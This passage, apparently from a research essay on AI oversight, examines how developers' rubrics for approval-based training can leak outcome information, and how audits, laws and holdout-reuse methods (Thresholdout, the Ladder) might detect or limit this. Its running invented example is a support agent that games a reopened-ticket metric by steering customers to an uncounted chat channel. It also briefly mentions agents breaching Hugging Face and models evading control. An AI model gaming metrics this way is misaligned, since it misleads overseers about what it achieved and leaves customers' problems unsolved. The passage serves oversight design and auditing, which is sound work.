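If the support agent's reinstall advice is deleting customers' settings, the company shouldn't wait two weeks for a signature to change the criteria. In emergencies like this, two people, one from outside the product team, could approve a change within an hour. The change would expire after 14 days unless it passed the normal procedure, and it could only lower the score of a harmful step. Developers who want to fit the rubric to a hack usually have to raise a score, so this restriction makes the fast route less useful to them.

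The restriction is imperfect because training responds to differences between scores. In the earlier example, overseers gave a question about the error message 6 points and a referral 3. Urgently deducting 4 points from the question would put the referral ahead. Teams may also start to call everything urgent, so a rising share of changes on the fast route is a warning sign. Often the company can fix the urgent problem without changing the criteria. The support company could block the reinstall advice in the live product, much as OpenAI first changed GPT-4o's standing instructions, and revise the rubric later.

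#### The referral line under these rules

Suppose a developer sees data showing that referred customers reopen few tickets, and proposes to reward referrals. She has to disclose that figure, so the approver treats the proposal as outcome-driven unless her reason for it holds up without the figure. Her reason is that referred customers get their problems solved in the chat. The company phones a sample of them, and they report no more solved problems than other customers, so the approver rejects the change.

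The procedure fails if the developer mentions the figure to a colleague on the rubric team, and the colleague then proposes the line with a sincere reason and truthfully declares that he has seen no data. Even then, the procedure still helps, because his reason implies the same prediction about the phone calls.

If the company considers 30 proposals a year and each takes three people two hours, the procedure takes 180 hours of work a year. That is a little over half the time overseers need to score one round of 10,000 steps at two minutes each. The bigger drawback is the performance lost when the company rejects useful changes because nobody could explain them.

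### What the law reaches

A developer could adopt all this voluntarily, but a rule that managers can quickly repeal gives little protection. Laws on the most capable AI models now require some companies to publish safety rules and follow them. Whether these laws cover an approval rubric depends mainly on how they define safety rules.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which comes from SB 53, requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. They must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material modification. The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, which are risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident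 must involve a model helping with certain weapons, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

A rubric for answering support tickets falls far outside this definition. The support company is also outside it unless it has more than $500 million in annual revenue and trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Even at a company that meets both conditions, an ordinary training rubric is not part of the framework, so developers can change the rubric's weights every week without publishing anything.

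However, a company that describes the separation in its framework, for example as a safeguard against models that learn to evade control, must comply with that description. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Repealing the safeguard would probably count as a material modification, but DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define that term. The company can also redact trade secrets, and the 30-day period lets it write the justification after the change. California's rule is therefore weaker than a requirement to give reasons before seeing results.

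New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the final version closely follows California's law in many respects. As in California, the duty concerns published safety protocols, so it covers a rubric only if the developer includes the rubric in its protocol. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The act also gives a new state office the power to make rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the law could develop further.

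Neither state requires an outside audit. A California Assembly analysis records that legislators removed an audit requirement that would have started in 2030, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York's final text also omits one. Illinois's SB 315, however, requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with the law and assess their internal controls for it, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

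The Illinois audit still follows the published framework, so an auditor has no reason to open a rubric that the framework doesn't mention. But if a developer wrote its change procedure into the framework, the auditor could check, for example, whether each change has a dated reason and an independent signature. The SEC considered a similar audit of rating agencies' reports on their internal controls and decided against it because its own staff already examined all ten registered agencies every year.

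The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering the rubric itself. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Annex XI requires this documentation to cover the training methods, the reasons for key design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for. In approval-based training, the rubric largely determines what the model optimises for, so a provider could hardly describe the training accurately without describing the rubric in some form. But a general description would probably be enough, and the act does not forbid revising the rubric to raise task success. The EU's voluntary code of practice includes a form for this documentation. For the most capable models, it adds a safety framework and reports on individual models. These cover a rubric only where the developer relies on it to reduce a serious risk.

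### Voluntary commitments

The voluntary commitments of 2026 are less precise about training. In September, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Companies face no legal penalty for ignoring it. The accord as reported does not require a company to place changes to approval criteria under those controls, but a company could do so, and the auditor could then test them.

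The embedded outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could in principle see much more. They could attend the meeting where a manager suggests another look at referrals. But OpenAI's pilot agreements exclude its internal messaging, where such a suggestion would often appear. To check the separation, an evaluator needs the change log, the messages around each change and the dates when developers first saw the results.

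## Audit approval criteria for outcome information

An auditor of the support company wants to know whether ticket results influenced what its approval scores reward. She can't find out by reading the rubric, because a repaired criterion can have the same wording as one fitted to results. She has to find out where each criterion came from, or look for signs in the scores that somebody fitted them to results. Both methods depend on what the company lets her see.

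### What auditors can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed outside assessments of leading AI developers as of December 2025. Most evaluators could only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, which is called black-box access. Few examined how a company makes decisions. Most assessments also covered a single point in time, while the companies kept changing their systems.

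Black-box access usually means access to the finished agent. An auditor who can only talk to the support agent may notice that it often refers customers to the chat, but she can't see the approval scores that trained it to do so or question the overseers who gave them. Even the least demanding test of approval criteria therefore requires more access than most evaluators had.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an auditor spends weeks or a few months with black-box access to several checkpoints, and mostly has to trust the developer's account of how it trained them. An audit at the next level lasts months and adds samples of training logs, records of decisions and interviews with staff. They expected this level to be practical by mid-2026. Auditing approval criteria requires roughly this level of assurance. The two highest levels, at which auditors may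 examine any area of concern and eventually rule out deliberate deception, were not yet feasible.

Access was narrow even after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Such terms would make it hard to audit approval criteria, because an auditor can't know which change to ask about before reading the records.

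Goyal and colleagues also trained small neural networks as auditors to test whether more queries or more computing power can make up for missing access. Extra queries and larger auditing networks helped more than access to the classifier's internals when the task was to estimate how differently the classifier treated two groups. But access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off the response to one input as the response to another.

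The support company's auditor faces both kinds of problem. With more queries, she can measure more precisely how much a judge model favours referrals, but she may still not know whether the company trains with that judge. She also cannot learn from queries why a developer added a line to the rubric.

### Five tests, from least access to most

The company's own staff could run all five tests, though they report to the managers who set the 75% target. An outside auditor would need the access listed.

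| Test | Access needed | Tried before? |
|---|---|---|
| Change a feature that should not matter | Queries to the overseers or judge model | On an agent's decisions, but not on approval criteria |
| Ask blind overseers to justify and re-score | Old and new rubrics, recorded steps | Researchers have re-scored answers to find judges' mistakes, but not to find outcome information |
| Compare approval with overseers' forecasts | Approval scores, forecasts and ticket results | No known trial |
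| Replay the change log | Change log, messages, records of who saw which results | Investigators reconstructed S&P's decisions from internal records, but no trial on a rubric is known |
| Run a known hack through the outer loop | The developers' time and their training system | With automatic selection, but not with a human team |

#### Changing a feature that should not matter

The auditor takes 200 recorded steps in which the agent refers a customer to the chat. She copies each one and changes only the channel, so that the agent invites the customer to reply to the ticket if the problem returns. Replying is at least as convenient for the customer, but it reopens the ticket, and the metric counts reopened tickets but not chats. If overseers prefer the chat version, their scores may reflect the metric. Farquhar and colleagues swapped loan applicants' nationalities for a similar reason, but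 they measured the agent's reward.

Suppose that under the new rubric the chat versions score 2.4 points higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 10, and that the differences have a standard deviation of 2 points. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.3$$

so the preference is not a matter of chance. Under the old rubric the difference was 0.1, which is within the margin. The auditor now knows that the new line created the preference. She doesn't yet know why the developers wrote it, and if the chat staff could issue refunds, the preference might be justified.

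She also has to guess which feature to change, whereas the MONA researchers knew that nationality was the shortcut because they had built the loan data. The metric's definition can guide her guess. It counts only tickets that customers reopen within seven days, so she could also compare "try this today" with "try this for ten days".

#### Asking blind overseers

The auditor next recruits 12 overseers who have never seen the company's results. They score 100 recorded steps by their own judgement, then again under the old and new rubrics in random order. They also write down how each of ten criteria helps the customer. Only the referral criterion is new, and she does not tell them this. She asks about all ten because asking about that one alone would show them what she suspects.

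In this invented audit, referrals average 3.2 points by the overseers' own judgement, 3.0 under the old rubric and 6.1 under the new one. The overseers can explain nine of the ten criteria, but not the one for referrals. Several suggest that customers feel looked after when they know where to turn, but none can say why a customer should switch channels instead of replying to the ticket.

Even if none of the twelve people can explain a criterion, up to 22% of similar overseers might be able to (at 95% confidence, since $1 - 0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.22$). One good explanation would be enough to justify the criterion, so the auditor should treat the group's failure as a reason to investigate and test the one explanation they offered.

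She does this by asking customers whether their problem is solved. At her request, the company assigns new tickets at random to the agents from before and after the change, and she phones 400 customers of each. Of the old agent's customers, 233 (58.25%) say their problem is solved, compared with 229 (57.25%) of the new agent's. The difference is −1 point, with a 95% margin of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5825 \times 0.4175 + 0.5725 \times 0.4275}{400}} \approx 6.8 \text{ points}$$

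The true change therefore probably lies between a fall of 7.8 points and a rise of 5.8. The company's metric rose 12 points, from 62% to 74%, and the survey rules out a real improvement of that size. It can't rule out a five-point improvement, which is what the company gained from having the agent ask for the software version. To reduce the margin of error to two points, the auditor would have to reach about 4,700 customers of each agent. The comparison also assumes that both groups are equally willing to answer the phone, but customers who have given up on the company may be less willing.

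#### Comparing approval with forecasts

If approval rests on foresight alone, it should not predict results much better than the overseers themselves can. To check this, the auditor asks them to estimate, before they learn how a ticket ended, the probability $F$ that it will stay closed. She then fits

$$\log\frac{P(m=1)}{P(m=0)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log\frac{F}{1-F} + \beta_2 A$$

where $m$ is 1 if the ticket stayed closed and $A$ is the approval score. A clearly positive $\beta_2$ means that the score contains information about results that the overseers' forecasts lack.

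Suppose the overseers expect referred tickets to stay closed as often as other tickets, about 62% of the time. In the first round, referred tickets stayed closed 23 percentage points more often than the others, a gap of more than six standard errors. The new rubric gives referrals more points, so its scores reflect a pattern that the overseers did not foresee.

The test fails if an overseer realises that nobody counts complaints in the chat. She will correctly forecast that a referral keeps the ticket closed, and that forecast will explain any approval she gives the referral for that reason. The auditor should also ask her how likely the problem is to be solved. If her approval follows her forecast that the ticket will stay closed but not her forecast that the problem will be solved, the criterion rewards the wrong thing, whether or not anyone has seen the results.

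#### Replaying the change log

An auditor with the company's internal records can compare the date of each change with when its author first saw results. At the support company, a developer opened the table of reopened tickets by type of step on a Monday, proposed the referral line on Wednesday and wrote down her reason for it on Thursday.

A rubric change just after new results arrive is suspicious, but the timing alone is weak evidence because teams usually revise rubrics then, between rounds. The direction of the changes is more informative. Suppose developers changed 20 weights in a year, and 17 of the changes went the way the latest results favoured. If each change were equally likely to go either way, 17 or more would match the results in only about one year in 780.

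That comparison is too harsh, because competent overseers also tend to favour steps that work. The auditor can ask her blind overseers which way they would have moved each weight. If they agree with the results 70% of the time, a team that relies on foresight would have about an 11% chance of matching the results in at least 17 of 20 cases, so such a match is no longer remarkable.

The auditor should also take the rubric and the judge's prompt directly from the training system. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can mislead if it examines a different configuration from the one in use. A company can easily hand over a tidy rubric while its judge uses a longer prompt.

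#### Running a known hack through the outer loop

The most demanding test is an experiment on the developers. The auditor gives them a small simulated help desk with a chat channel whose contacts aren't counted, and asks them to train an agent for three rounds by their usual procedure. She knows the agent can exploit this gap by referring customers to chat, and she watches whether the developers' rubric starts giving points for those referrals. Other teams follow the same procedure but see scrambled results. If referrals gain points only in the teams that saw real results, retuning is the likely cause.

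Krueger and colleagues ran similar unit tests, but an algorithm rather than a team chose which learners survived. A learner can miss an opportunity because of limited capacity, too little training or bad luck, and developers can miss one for similar reasons. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence unless the hack is easy to see in the results the developers receive.

A human team is also much more expensive to test than an algorithm. If six teams took part and none rewarded the hack, the true failure rate could still be as high as 39%. Developers will probably be more careful when they know an auditor is watching than when they face a deadline. A safeguard that works in a small environment may fail in a larger one, as context swapping did in the news recommender.

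### Repeated looks at the same results

An audit can weaken the separation. If the auditor tells the rubric team that the referral line failed her phone survey, the team has learned something from outcomes. If the team then rewrites the line and resubmits it, they will learn more from her next verdict. Machine learning researchers have a similar problem with holdout sets, which are data they keep out of training to test a model. The first test gives a fair estimate, but if they keep adjusting the model in response and retesting it on the same data, they gradually fit it to the quirks of that sample.

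In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this on data with nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. From the attributes whose correlation with the labels held in both sets, they built a classifier using the 500 with the strongest correlation in training. It scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% on new data.

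#### The reusable holdout

Their remedy, called Thresholdout, is a program that controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. The analyst asks for the average of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as the share of examples a classifier gets right. The program calculates it on both the training set and the holdout set. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, it returns the training average, which the analyst could have calculated anyway. Otherwise it returns the holdout average with noise added and deducts one from a budget $B$, and it stops answering when the budget runs out.

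Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\beta$, every answer to $m$ questions is within $\tau$ of the true average until about $B$ of the questions have overfitted. The holdout set must contain at least

$$n = O\!\left(\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\right)\cdot \min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\!\big(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau\big)}\right\}$$

independent examples. The number of questions appears only inside logarithms, so the analyst can ask a great many, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50%.

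A related method, SparseValidate, returns only yes or no and stops after a fixed number of alarms. This suits an auditor who gives verdicts on proposed criteria. If she answers up to 30 questions in a year and stops after two alarms, there are $1 + 30 + 435 = 466$ possible sets of answers, so the rubric team can learn at most just under nine bits, compared with 30 bits from 30 unrestricted yes-or-no answers.

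#### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies competitions in which contestants repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. On an ordinary leaderboard, a contestant can submit random guesses, keep those that score better than chance and combine them by majority vote. The combined guesses score well on the leaderboard's examples but no better than chance on any others. After $k$ submissions scored on $n$ examples, the leaderboard's error can be on the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$.

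The Ladder reports a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by more than a margin $\eta$, and rounds it to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the old best. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, it can announce only about $1/\eta$ improvements, however many submissions it receives. With a suitable margin, the error in the best score is, with high probability, at most of the order

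$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

so it grows very slowly with the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt also recalculated the rankings for 1,785 real submissions to a contest on the website Kaggle, using a version that sets its own margin. The order hardly changed, although that contest had seen little overfitting to begin with. They suggest that the Ladder also explains why reusing a holdout set often does little harm, because analysts who only check whether a new model is clearly better than their best one are in effect following its rule.

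#### Capping what the rubric team learns

The support company could apply the same idea to its monthly figure by having its results team tell the rubric team only when an agent first reaches an agreed level. Over 12 months, the rubric team could then learn no more than the logarithm of the number of possible announcement sequences.

| What the rubric team hears each month | Possible sequences in a year | Bits |
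|---|---|---|
| The figure in whole points, from 62% to 75% | About 57 trillion | 45.7 |
| Whether an agent has reached 65%, 68%, 71% or 74% | 1,820 | 10.8 |
| Whether an agent has reached 75% | 13 | 3.7 |

Only the last option fits within the yearly allowance of six bits suggested earlier, and it leaves little room for the auditor's verdicts. Everyone on the rubric team also has to share one allowance. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the data the Ladder needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. Five developers who question the results team separately and then compare notes are in the same position as a contestant with five accounts.

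#### Where the analogy fails

Thresholdout and the Ladder protect analysts from patterns that exist only in one sample. They don't address the link between referrals and closed tickets, which is real and would also appear in a fresh sample of a million tickets. Farquhar and colleagues likewise distinguish overfitting, which is a failure to generalise, from reward hacking, which comes from a badly specified reward and can occur even when a model generalises perfectly.

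For the same reason, an analyst who has overused a holdout set can collect another and start again, but each new month of tickets gives the support company's developers another chance to learn that referrals raise the metric. The company's allowance therefore has to cover all the results the developers ever see, without resetting for each new batch.

The noise in Thresholdout doesn't help much either. It comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect an answer. A pattern shared by 170 tickets still shows up in the answers, because the noise is meant to leave averages nearly intact. Thresholdout's guarantees also assume that all examples come from one fixed distribution, but each new support agent changes which tickets customers reopen.

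The counting argument carries over because, as Dwork and colleagues note, their bound based on the length of the answers doesn't assume anything about how the data arose. If the rubric team receives one of only 13 possible sequences, the results can influence the rubric in at most 13 ways, whatever the tickets contain. This limits how precisely the team can fit the rubric to results, but even one bit of information is too much if it leads the team to reward referrals.

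### False alarms and misses

Suppose the auditor tests 30 changes a year, of which three are fits. If her tests catch 80% of fits and wrongly flag 5% of repairs, she can expect 2.4 correct alarms and 1.35 false ones a year, so about a third of her alarms are false. If only one change in 30 is a fit, nearly two-thirds of her alarms are false. Requiring two tests to agree would help less than it seems to, because several of the tests rely on the same blind overseers and share the overseers' mistakes.

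An audit can mistake good forecasting for leaked outcome information. An overseer with ten years of experience may approve steps that turn out well more often than the auditor's panel would predict, even though she has seen no results from this agent. Comparing her approvals with her own forecasts removes some of these false alarms. Others remain because a sound rubric can help people combine what they know, so its scores can predict outcomes better than their unaided forecasts without any leak.

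Such an alarm can still be useful. For example, an overseer who relied on a prediction market might approve a hack before any result existed, because traders had foreseen its high reward. The auditor would be right to question the score, even though no outcome information had leaked.

Audits can miss outcome information that staff remember. A developer who moves from the results team to the rubric team still remembers how referrals affected the metric, and access logs won't show whether she uses that knowledge. Interviews help only a little, because she may sincerely but wrongly believe that she ignored it, as some of Baron and Hershey's students did.

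Judge models raise a similar problem. A language model may have learned during pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text, that moving customers to another channel reduces repeat tickets. Hiding the company's results doesn't make such a model blind. Before using one as a blind overseer, the auditor can ask it to predict how referrals affect the metric. If it predicts fewer reopened tickets, she can't treat its approval of referrals as independent of outcomes. Even if it predicts no change, it may have learned to prefer replies that keep tickets closed.
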